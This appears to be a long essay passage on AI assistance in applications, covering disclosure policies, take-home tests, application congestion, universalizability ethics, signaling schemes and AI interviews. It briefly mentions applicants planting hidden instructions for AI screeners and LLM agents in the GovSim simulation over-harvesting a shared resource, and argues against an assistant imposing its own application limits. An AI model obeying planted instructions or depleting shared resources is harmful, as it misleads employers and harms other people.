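The fully informed recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment did not mark down letters that involved ChatGPT, so the penalty isn't inevitable. Recruiters may react differently when they know about every candidate's ChatGPT use than when a single candidate admits using it.

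UKRI tries to remove the penalty for declaring AI use. Under its rules, a declaration has no effect on the assessment, and assessors must not consider or speculate about whether an applicant used AI. Wellcome also keeps declarations out of its assessments. UKRI's ban on speculation also protects honest writers, since assessors can't mark them down on a hunch. An employer could adopt the same rules for cover letters, but not for a test of unaided skill, where the employer needs to know who did the work.

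### "Finish this take-home test for me"

Suppose the analyst finds half of the planted errors, then pastes the spreadsheet and the instructions into an assistant and asks it to finish. The assistant's response should depend on those instructions.

If the hospital forbids AI, the assistant should decline, because anything it writes would become a false claim about her. She may object that she will use AI every day in the job. That could well be true and is a good argument to put to the manager, but the hospital may have a reason to want someone who notices a wrong figure without help. Explaining the relevant statistics would probably break the rule too. The assistant can still help her ask the manager for more time, or suggest that she submit what she has with a note in her own words on what she would do next. After she has handed it in, the assistant can go through the rest with her.

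If the manager allows AI, the assistant can finish the test. It has no duty to hold back so that the manager learns more about the candidate, since the manager chose the terms. It should follow any conditions, such as a request to list the tools used or to have the candidate write the commentary unaided. Explaining each step to the candidate would also help her, because the manager may ask about the steps in an interview.

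If the instructions don't mention AI, the assistant has to infer from context whether its help is allowed. A time limit, the word "assessment" and a request to show her reasoning all suggest that the manager is relying on the applicant's own skill. If people would object to a friend finishing the test for her, the absence of a rule about AI hardly matters. But employers have different defaults. Anthropic's published default is no AI in take-homes, while an engineer applying to Canva might reasonably assume that AI is allowed.

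The assistant doesn't need to ask before fixing a typo in a candidate's notes or explaining an error message. Before writing her remaining answers, it should ask whether the employer allows this, because the answer would change what it ought to do and she can often find out with a quick email. If she can't reach anyone before the deadline, the assistant can help her understand the problem and debug code she has written, and offer to draft a sentence telling the manager what it did. Including that sentence would avoid implying that she worked alone, even if the assistant had finished the test, though she might lose the job for disclosing its help.

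The assistant has good reason to leave the choice to her. She may have an email from the recruiter that the assistant hasn't seen, she knows the habits of her profession, and she will face the consequences if the manager objects. The same request could come from someone practicing on an old test, or from an employer checking whether AI can pass a new one, as Hume did with his. An assistant that treated everyone who made this request as a cheat would misjudge many of them. So if she says that the hospital permits AI, the assistant should normally believe her.

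Her authority is weaker when she says the hospital forbids Claude's help and she wants the answers anyway. She can choose to risk getting caught, but the candidate who did the test unaided never agreed to compete against Claude.

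## What follows if every applicant uses the same help

A candidate who has Claude finish her take-home test gains an advantage over candidates who work alone, and she loses it once they all do the same. The four tests for whether an evaluator's judgment has been disabled can't detect this problem because they apply to one application at a time.

### Fifty applications instead of five

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, and 100 employers have one job each and five hours to read applications. If everyone applies for five jobs, each employer gets 50 applications and can spend six minutes on each. If everyone then gets an auto-apply agent and applies for fifty, there are still only 100 jobs, but each employer gets 500 applications and has 36 seconds for each.

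The table adds two cases in between. To isolate the effect of volume, it assumes that employers choose at random.

| Who sends fifty | Applications per job | Reading time for each | Chance of an offer, sending fifty | Chance of an offer, sending five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 6 minutes | | 10% |
| One applicant | 50 or 51 | About 6 minutes | 63% | 10% |
| 200 applicants | 140 | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 30% | 4% |
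| Everyone | 500 | 36 seconds | 10% | |

When one applicant sends fifty applications instead of five, 45 employers each get one more, and they spend about 7 seconds less reading each application. Nobody would notice the lost seconds, but her chance of an offer rises from 10% to 63%, so others have good reason to copy her. Once they all send fifty, her chance is back to 10%, and if she alone returned to five, it would fall to about 1%.

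Applicants face a collective-action problem. Each one does better by sending more applications, whatever the others do, but when everyone sends more, no applicant gains and employers choose less carefully.

If each applicant sends fifty applications instead of five, and managers still spend half an hour in total reading them, each application gets 36 seconds instead of six minutes. A manager then no longer has time to check a claim. Employers also no longer learn that an applicant chose their job as one of only five.

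The example exaggerates in some ways. A real applicant gains little from applying for jobs she is unsuited to. An applicant who doesn't know which employers would want her may also need to apply widely to find a good match. An AI screener could read all 500 applications in full, though its blind spots would then affect all of them.

### Can seven seconds be a wrong?

The applicant who sends fifty applications could say she has harmed nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered this defense in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that adds an unnoticeable amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, but each can say no victim felt the difference. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. In the hiring example, the lost seconds add up to almost four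 and a half hours of reading time that would have gone to other people.

Shelly Kagan offered a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He argued that if many small acts together make someone worse off, at least one of them must have made a difference, so each carries some risk of being that one. Suppose a manager reads up to 100 applications personally but turns on a filter when the 101st arrives. If an applicant has a 1% chance of sending the 101st, and the filter would leave 100 people without a human reader, then her application leaves one person without a human reader on average.

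In a reply to Kagan the same year, Julia Nefsky argued that harm may have no sharp starting point, and that even where it has one, the expected harm may not outweigh what the person gains by acting. Both points apply to hiring, because a tired manager's attention fades gradually, and one more application triggers nothing once the pile has passed 100. Kagan's argument is therefore weakest where managers already have the most applications to read.

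### Imagining that everyone did it

Universalizability is a test of whether an action could be accepted, or would still work, if everyone in the same position did it. It doesn't depend on the effect of any single application. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applies a version of this test to an ambulance driver who uses the siren on trips that aren't emergencies. The siren clears the road only because other drivers believe there is an emergency. If all ambulances used their sirens on every trip, people would ignore them, and the driver would no longer save time. A generated cover letter that imitates strong interest in a job depends in the same way on other applicants' sincerity.

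Whether universal résumé editing defeats an applicant's purpose can depend on how she describes that purpose. It does if she wants to look better than everyone else, and universal interview practice would defeat that purpose too. But she can still edit her résumé to show the manager what she has done, even when everyone else does the same.

Rule consequentialism avoids this difficulty by comparing what would happen if people generally accepted one rule or another. A rule of applying only for jobs one could get and would take seems better than a rule of applying for everything, because it saves reading time without depriving applicants of a realistic chance. But someone has to predict the results of each rule, which is hard when employers keep changing how they select applicants.

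### When people reason this way

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether ordinary people use such reasoning. Participants read about John, one of twenty vacationers fishing in a lake, who wants to use a powerful new hook. The fish will die out if more than seven people use the hook, but John knows that nobody else will.

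When the other vacationers had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought John could use it. When the vacationers all wanted to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% did. John's action had the same result in both versions, so participants who considered only what would actually happen had no reason to answer differently. In a second experiment, 93% approved when any number of people could use the hook safely, compared with 51% when too many users would destroy the fish.

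Levine and colleagues think people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do something. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone can safely feel free to become one because few people want to.

They also tested the Kantian idea that an action is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone did it. In this version, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits even if everyone used it and the fish died. Participants still judged him more harshly when the fishermen also wanted to use the oil, apparently because they were thinking about everyone's welfare.

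Only a minority clearly reasoned this way. When the researchers varied how many people wanted the hook, 55% of participants always approved of John using it and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would die out. Children aged four to eleven showed the same pattern more weakly. The researchers excluded 39% of participants in the first lake experiment for failing control questions, so the adult results describe only careful readers.

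Kwon and colleagues (2023) later found that people also use this reasoning without prompting when they judge rule-breaking, according to *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025).

The number of people who want to do something depends on how much effort it takes. Few applicants would have written fifty tailored letters by hand, so the freedom to do so was harmless. Suppose a manager needs two minutes to judge an application properly and therefore has time for 150. In the example, the average pile exceeds that limit once more than about 220 of the 1,000 applicants send fifty each. If a $20 agent makes nearly everyone want to send fifty, the freedom to do so fails the test, even though the act is the same as before.

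### AI agents with a shared resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) also tried this reasoning on AI in *Cooperate or Collapse*. They built GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource. In one scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can catch 10 tons each a month indefinitely, but if the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers.

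GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, preserved the resource for a full year in 53% of runs. The researchers then added a sentence to the agents' memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Across nearly all the models, the warning made the resource last four months longer on average.

The result is weak evidence that moral reasoning helped, because the sentence also told the agents the sustainable limit, which they otherwise had to calculate. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) likewise describes the sentence as a possible remedy for agents' failure to predict the long-term effects of their actions. The models are also long out of date. Researchers still use GovSim with newer models, but *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it to study how relationships between agents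 affect cooperation.

Two other results from 2024 are closer to the situation of job applicants. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource more. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit, the average gain fell by almost half. Job applicants who don't know each other can't agree on a limit either, and some will ignore any limit that others keep.

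### Which kinds of help pass

Help that brings out true, relevant experience holds up best when every applicant uses it. If every nurse who has done an infection audit mentions it, managers learn more about all of them, and no nurse's gain depends on others leaving it out.

Editing is also acceptable for most jobs when every applicant uses it, because it makes applications easier for managers to read and leaves the facts the same. The exceptions are jobs that depend on the applicant's own writing, such as press officer.

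If every applicant sends a letter generated entirely from the job advertisement, employers can't use the letters to judge interest, so the letters fail the siren test if applicants mean them to show it. But applicants save hours of work, and an employer that knows the letters are generated this way can stop asking for them.

Sending out applications indiscriminately works only while other applicants hold back, so it fails if everyone does it. Applying widely for suitable jobs is easier to defend, especially when many advertised jobs aren't really open.

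Hidden instructions fail too, since the gain nearly vanishes when most applicants use them. But even one hidden instruction can take a place from a better candidate, so the objection doesn't depend on everyone using them. Levine and colleagues make the same point about armed robbery. It does harm every time, so we can explain why it is wrong without asking what would happen if everyone did it.

### One assistant and a million requests

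For a human applicant, "what if everyone did that?" is hypothetical, because her decision to send fifty applications doesn't make anyone else do so. But the same AI model helps a great many applicants, and if it is disposed to grant a request from one, it will usually grant the same request from others. In the hiring example, if 200 applicants use one assistant that sends fifty applications on request, that disposition cuts reading time from six minutes to just over two.

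Askell and colleagues describe Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". They suggest imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas. Most of the people asking are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. Askell and colleagues add that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the help, while others are fine even if most users have bad intentions, because the help could do little harm.

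This example is about the mix of intentions among the people asking, but congestion doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. If 1,000 honest people ask an agent to apply for every job they might conceivably get, helping each of them looks reasonable, but the agent also has to consider what happens when it helps all 1,000 at once.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be careful about nudging people toward its own views, because it talks with so many people that it could make their views more alike. The same concern applies to admissions essays. If an assistant suggests to every student with a family shop that the experience taught them resilience, admissions officers will read many essays with the same lesson. If it first asks each student what they remember about the shop, it will get different answers.

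Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, points out that Anthropic's document doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory. Under this theory, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The theory fits an assistant unusually well because many copies of the model run the same function, whereas two job seekers may reason alike but can't count on it.

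People can also spread a practice by copying each other. *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) notes that Kant's test constrains principles and doesn't predict what people will do. But where each act inspires more than one imitation on average, acting on a principle in public can start it spreading, so the example of someone with a wide reach matters more. An assistant's choices can also spread this way if applicants who lose to people sending many applications start sending more themselves.

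### If only one assistant refuses

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants use an assistant that won't send more than five applications, while the other 800 have agents that send fifty. Each employer now gets 410 applications instead of 500 and can read each one for 44 seconds instead of 36, which is a very small improvement. Nearly all the harm falls on the 200 applicants, whose chance of an offer drops from about 10% to about 1%.

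This is a good argument against an assistant imposing its own limit. Askell and colleagues also say that Claude doesn't need to act as if it were the last line of defense against misuse.

The assistant can still leave out applications that have no chance. If 30 of each person's 50 applications are for jobs they can't get, perhaps because the employer won't sponsor a visa, dropping those reduces the pile from 500 to 200 and gives each remaining application 90 seconds. Nobody loses a realistic chance, so an assistant can do this whatever its competitors do.

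The objection is much weaker for hidden instructions, because a recruiter who finds them may reject the applicant. The applicant's ability to get the text elsewhere also doesn't settle whether Claude should provide it. Askell and colleagues, for example, want Claude to hesitate over detailed instructions for making dangerous gases even if the user could find them elsewhere.

### Fairness to weaker writers

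Refusing to help can also be unfair. If an assistant declined to edit letters, applicants with paid coaches or educated friends would regain their old advantage, and selection would be no more honest.

The universalizability test supports this argument. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes it as a way to check whether someone is claiming a special privilege that they couldn't grant to everyone. A free assistant's edits are easier to grant to everyone than coaching that costs hundreds of dollars. Suppose two analysts are equally good, but one writes in her third language. If the assistant edits both letters, the manager can compare their work instead of their English. In the experiments with human readers, weaker writers also often gained the most from help.

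This argument applies only to help that removes a disadvantage irrelevant to the job. It doesn't justify inventing experience or sending fifty applications, which puts people without an agent further behind. Equal help with writing also doesn't guarantee equal chances. On Freelancer.com, employers who could no longer learn much from letters relied more on reputation, which newcomers lacked. That is a reason to find a fairer way to judge newcomers, not to withhold help from poor writers.

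### Whose rules?

Employers and universities know what they want to learn about applicants, and they bear the consequences of whom they choose. An AI company knows neither the job nor the other candidates. If it decided how polished a letter could be or how many jobs a person could apply for, one company's rule would affect millions of people who had no say in it. So when an employer or university has set a reasonable rule, the assistant should generally follow it instead of making its own.

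Selectors can't do everything, though. An employer can ban hidden instructions, but it can't enforce the ban against those it doesn't find. The company that makes the assistant can prevent some of them from being written. A job site can also set one limit on how many applications each person sends across all employers, which an individual employer can't do. Applicants who would hurt their chances by cutting back alone might welcome a limit that also applies to their rivals. If the site allows six applications a month, the assistant can help the analyst choose the six jobs that suit her best.

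## How selectors change their procedures, and what works

Employers, universities and funders are trying several changes to their procedures. Some make applicants choose where to apply, some let the evaluator watch applicants work, and some rely on a person who has already seen them work. A limit of six applications a month, for example, gives evaluators more time to read and shows that the applicant preferred this job to others, though it doesn't make letters any harder to write.

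### Limits and fees

NIH's limit of six grant applications a year took effect only in September 2025, and job platforms have been more cautious. LinkedIn spent part of 2025 testing daily limits on its quick application form, according to *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), a post on economist Alvin Roth's blog that quotes reporting by Aki Ito of Business Insider. LinkedIn also began telling people whether they were a high, medium or low match for a job.

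A fee also makes applicants choose, but it is hardest on those with the least money. At $10 per application, fifty applications would cost $500, which a well-paid analyst could afford more easily than an unemployed one. Tedious forms used to make applicants somewhat more selective too. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) suggested that universities' separate online application systems might deter the least serious applicants. An auto-apply agent can now fill in those forms, so they mostly deter people who apply by hand.

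A hard limit treats rich and poor alike, but it hurts applicants who need many attempts because employers tend to overlook them.

### Two signals for each economist

Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each job candidate signal particular interest to up to two employers. At the time, candidates applied to about 80 employers on average, so employers couldn't tell who would accept an offer, and some passed over strong candidates they assumed would decline.

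The signal is free. It is informative because a candidate who sends it to one employer can't send it to another. Candidates have only two signals each, even if an AI assistant writes 80 enthusiastic letters for them.

Suppose two employers can each interview one of two equally good candidates. If both choose at random, half the time they pick the same person and the other gets no interview. Now suppose each candidate first sends a signal to one employer, chosen at random. Half the time each employer receives one signal, and they interview different candidates. The rest of the time both signals go to the same employer and the employers choose at random again, so the chance that they pick the same person falls from 50% to 25%.

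Coles and colleagues considered randomly deleting some signals to measure their effect, but many economists thought such an experiment inappropriate in a real job market. The researchers instead asked candidates where they would have sent a third signal. Candidates got interviews from 31.5% of the economics departments they signaled, compared with 24.7% of those where they would have sent a third signal. About 39% of the people who sent signals in 2007 and 2008 answered the survey about results.

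The difference was larger where employers had more reason to doubt a candidate's interest. It was 21 percentage points at liberal arts colleges and 15 points in small towns, but only 2 points in larger places. Some candidates may have signaled the departments that suited them best, so the signal may not explain the whole difference.

A successful signal can also take an interview from another applicant. *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets* (Coles, Kushnir and Niederle, 2013) found in a theoretical model that letting each worker send one signal increases the number of matches and makes workers better off overall, but may help or hurt employers. The AEA still allows each candidate two signals, and scheduled this year's to reach employers on December 3 (*Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*, 2026).

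### Signals for new doctors

In the 2021 application cycle for American residencies, the hospital training that follows medical school, ear, nose and throat surgery (otolaryngology) became the first specialty to give applicants signals. Each applicant had five to send to programs. In *Interview Invitations for Otolaryngology Residency Positions Across Demographic Groups*, Pletcher, Chang and colleagues (2023) matched signals with interview records for 548 applicants and 85 programs. Programs offered interviews to 48% of the applicants who had signaled them and 10% of those who had not.

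Applicants presumably signaled programs where they already had a better chance. To account for this, an earlier survey of the same applicants asked which program each would have signaled next. They received interviews from 58% of the programs they signaled, 23% of their next choices and 14% of all programs they hadn't signaled. Most of the gap remained even against the next choices, which were likely to be similar programs, but only 42% of applicants responded to the survey.

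In *Characterization of Applicant Preference Signals*, Grauer, Ranti and colleagues (2023) studied all 553 applicants in urology. Signaling interest in a program was the factor most strongly associated with getting an interview there, but programs didn't rank applicants who had signaled them any higher after the interview. Signals ought to work this way, since an interview is a better source of information about ability.

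Giving applicants five signals did not reduce the number of applications. The average otolaryngology applicant sent 69 the year before signaling began and 73 in its first year. Larger numbers of signals did reduce applications. When orthopedic surgery introduced 30 signals, applications per student fell by 11%. After otolaryngology raised its number to 25, the average program received 259 applications, down from 354, according to preliminary figures cited in *Preference Signals and Interview Invitations*.

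Applicants had good reason to stop applying without a signal. The table shows the percentage of applicants whom the median program interviewed in the 2025–2026 cycle, among those who sent a signal and those who did not (Association of American Medical Colleges [AAMC], 2026). MD and DO are the two American medical degrees.

| Specialty | MD, signal | MD, none | DO, signal | DO, none | International, signal | International, none |
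|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 78% | 49% | 75% | 45% | 12% | 4% |
| Pediatrics | 86% | 59% | 83% | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| Psychiatry | 58% | 10% | 46% | 4% | 14% | 1% |
| Orthopedic surgery | 26% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures don't control for everything else that programs consider. Family medicine allowed 5 signals and orthopedic surgery allowed 30, according to *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025). When applicants have 30 signals, sending one shows only modest interest, and an application without one is nearly worthless, so the signals in effect limit each applicant to 30 applications. A selector therefore has to decide whether it mainly wants to identify the keenest applicants or to reduce the number of applications. Some specialties try to do both by offering a few "gold" signals and a larger number of "silver" ones.

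In 2026, residency applications across the whole system were at their lowest in at least five years, according to *Here's how many residency programs medical students really apply to*, an American Medical Association article by Brendan Murphy. Murphy attributes most of the decline to signals, but better information for applicants may also have contributed.

Pletcher and colleagues found no significant difference in the benefit of signals between men and women or between minority applicants and others. *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties* (2023), a larger study of three specialties, had broadly similar results. International graduates benefited much less. In family medicine, an MD graduate without a signal was four times as likely to get an interview as an international graduate with one. A signal can convince a program that an applicant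 would come, but it can't make the program trust an unfamiliar medical school. A limit on applications also affects international graduates more, because they sent 114 on average in 2026, against 54 for MD graduates.

### One dream job a month

Greenhouse (2025) brought the idea to ordinary hiring in June 2025 with Dream Job, which lets a job seeker mark one application a month as their top choice. People had sent nearly half a million of these applications by July 2026. The company's chief executive, Daniel Chait, told Fortune (2026) that employers hired the senders at about five times the usual rate.

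The comparison doesn't account for applicants choosing jobs that suit them. In otolaryngology, the interview rate at signaled programs was four times the rate at all other programs, but only two and a half times the rate at applicants' next choice. The true effect of Dream Job is probably well below fivefold too. Greenhouse could check this by asking applicants for a second choice and comparing the results.

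LinkedIn says its own version, Top Choice, makes a message from a recruiter 43% more likely. Only premium members can use it, so a recruiter who relies on it will overlook equally interested people who don't pay.

### Interviews by AI

Most employers rely on letters and filters partly because they can't interview everyone, which an AI interviewer can do. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested one in a large randomized experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month.

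Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose. The agent said at the start that it was an AI, then followed the recruiters' interview guide and asked follow-up questions. Applicants who completed the interview took a half-hour test of language and reasoning. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

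| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about 10 more offers, 10 more people starting work and 8 more still employed there a month later. All three increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The company's recruiters had expected worse results from the AI.

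Recruiters gave fewer low scores and more medium ones to people they hadn't interviewed themselves, so they may have been more lenient toward them. If leniency had let in weaker workers, more of them should have left early, but about 82% of those who started in each group were still employed a month later. The newer version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. However, a month is a short time, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study.

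The AI probably helped by asking about more topics. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Recruiters also ended far more interviews early because an applicant didn't seem to meet a requirement.

The system had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. An employer that interviews all 500 applicants this way still has to find somebody to assess 500 conversations or let software do it, and the experiment didn't test assessment by software.

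The results may not apply to hiring the hospital's data analyst. A phone conversation in English directly samples call-center work, but it reveals much less about whether someone will notice a wrong figure. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns that an AI interviewer can converse fluently while rewarding a style of speech unrelated to the job. Applicants who stammer, or whose accent the software mishears, could be at a disadvantage, so an employer needs to offer them another format.

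The experiment also did not measure whether applicants had AI help during the call. An applicant at home can read a chatbot's answers aloud. AI interviews mainly save evaluators time, and they establish who is answering only if the applicant is somewhere the employer can see them.

Employers are adopting AI interviews anyway. Greenhouse has bought an AI interviewing company so that every applicant can have an interview. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reported in December that about two-fifths of recruiters in a Greenhouse survey said AI interviews had helped them spot strong candidates they might have missed. This was the same survey in which most recruiters believed they had rejected real people as fakes. More than half of the employers had added another interview with a human. The recruiters' opinions are much weaker evidence than the experiment in the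 Philippines.

### Supervised tests and identity checks

If a hospital manager watches an applicant for an analyst job find the errors in a spreadsheet, the manager knows who found them. With supervision, employers don't have to assume that applicants did the work themselves, however good AI assistants become. The case for supervision rests more on this reasoning than on trials comparing the people employers hire with and without it.

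Many companies now hold final interviews in person, according to Fortune (2025). In the same article, Chait recommends asking applicants more questions, such as what kind of company culture they like. The extra questions might deter someone who applies by hand, but an AI assistant can answer them in seconds.

Traveling to a test costs applicants money and often a day's pay. If it costs each person $60, inviting all 400 applicants would cost them $24,000, while inviting eight finalists would cost $480, which the hospital could easily reimburse. But testing only finalists can't help a good analyst whom an earlier filter rejected. A short test at a local center, open to anyone who meets the basic requirements, would be fairer to people with unimpressive résumés, though somebody would have to pay for the supervision.

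A supervised test is also useless if a stand-in takes it, and a stand-in did appear in The Markup's video interview. Checking identity documents can prevent this. It can also protect application limits and signals of interest, because a person with three accounts could otherwise name three dream jobs a month. But an identity check doesn't measure ability, and it requires applicants to trust a stranger with sensitive documents. Employers can reduce the risk to applicants by checking only finalists.

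### Work trials and references

A trial, such as the first tenth of a freelance project, gives the employer a sample of the job. Medicine has a longer version, the away rotation, in which a student works temporarily at a hospital where they may later apply. *How program signals affect Match odds in competitive specialties*, another article by Murphy, describes a study of 4,469 applications from 2021 to 2024. A signal roughly tripled an applicant's chance of matching with a program. A connection to the region, such as family or earlier study there, raised it more than fourfold, and an away rotation raised it ninefold.

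Students choose rotations at hospitals they like, and hospitals choose whom to accept, so the rotation itself didn't cause all of that difference. But a department that has worked with a student has seen things no letter could show. A student may have to pay for travel and a second rent to do a rotation, and one who can't afford it may have only a signal, which counts for less.

Paying people for a trial removes part of this unfairness, but an analyst who already has a job might only have time for a weekend task. If she does it at home, the manager again can't tell who did the work.

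References let an employer learn from how an applicant performed for someone else. They favor people who have already worked for someone willing to vouch for them, and informal referrals favor people with contacts. A selector can extend this advantage to more people. Heller and Kessler, in *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, studied 43,409 participants in New York City's summer jobs program and gave a random subset recommendation letters based on their supervisors' feedback.

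The letters raised employment the following year by 3 percentage points and total earnings over four years by $1,349, or 4.9%. They helped employers pick out productive workers, and the young people hadn't searched harder or become more confident. The extra work did make it harder for some to finish high school on time. A chatbot can imitate the wording of such a letter, so employers need a way to confirm it with the program. With that safeguard, this is the best evidence that newcomers can get a credible record without contacts.

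### Drawing lots for grants

Funders can't ask a biologist to carry out a tenth of a three-year project before awarding a grant. Some, including the British Academy and the Swiss National Science Foundation, have used partial lotteries, in which reviewers draw lots among the proposals they can't rank against each other.

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for ten. Reviewers agree that five are outstanding and 75 aren't good enough, but they can't rank the other 20. The funder supports the top five and picks five more from the 20 by lottery, giving each a 25% chance. Applicants then gain nothing by polishing a proposal so that it ranks slightly higher within the 20. They can still gain a 25% chance by polishing a weak proposal enough to get it into the lottery, so reviewers have to decide carefully which proposals qualify.

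The draw saves the time reviewers would have spent on distinctions they can't make reliably, and it stops a famous name or fluent prose from settling a close decision. It doesn't give the funder any new information, and a researcher whose proposal really was the sixth best is worse off under it. A lottery also needs a limit on applications, since someone who submits four acceptable proposals would otherwise get four chances.

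### Accepting AI help and asking for different evidence

If the hospital banned AI from cover letters, it would have to guess which applicants had obeyed. The manager would still learn little about their interest or skill if the hospital allowed AI and kept judging the letters.

A better option is to drop the letter. The application form could ask for two or three pieces of relevant work and the name of someone who can confirm each. Applicants could use any assistant they liked to describe the work, as the nurse did with her infection audit. To show interest, they could use a job site's signal that each applicant can send to only a few employers. A supervised, hour-long spreadsheet test could show skill. Nobody has tested this combination. Asking for confirmed work would favor people who already have some, so the hospital should let newcomers qualify through the test alone.

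Take-home tests that allow AI are cheaper to run than supervised ones, but employers may have to redesign them whenever a stronger model appears, as Anthropic found with its engineering test.

Universities have a harder problem because they often want to see how an applicant reflects on her life. A supervised essay would show that she can write, but an hour in an exam room rewards quick composition more than reflection. Interviewing her about the essay she wrote at home might reveal more, but the university would need enough interviewers and would have to let applicants talk by video instead of traveling. Funders could also interview shortlisted researchers about why they chose a method and what they would do if it failed.
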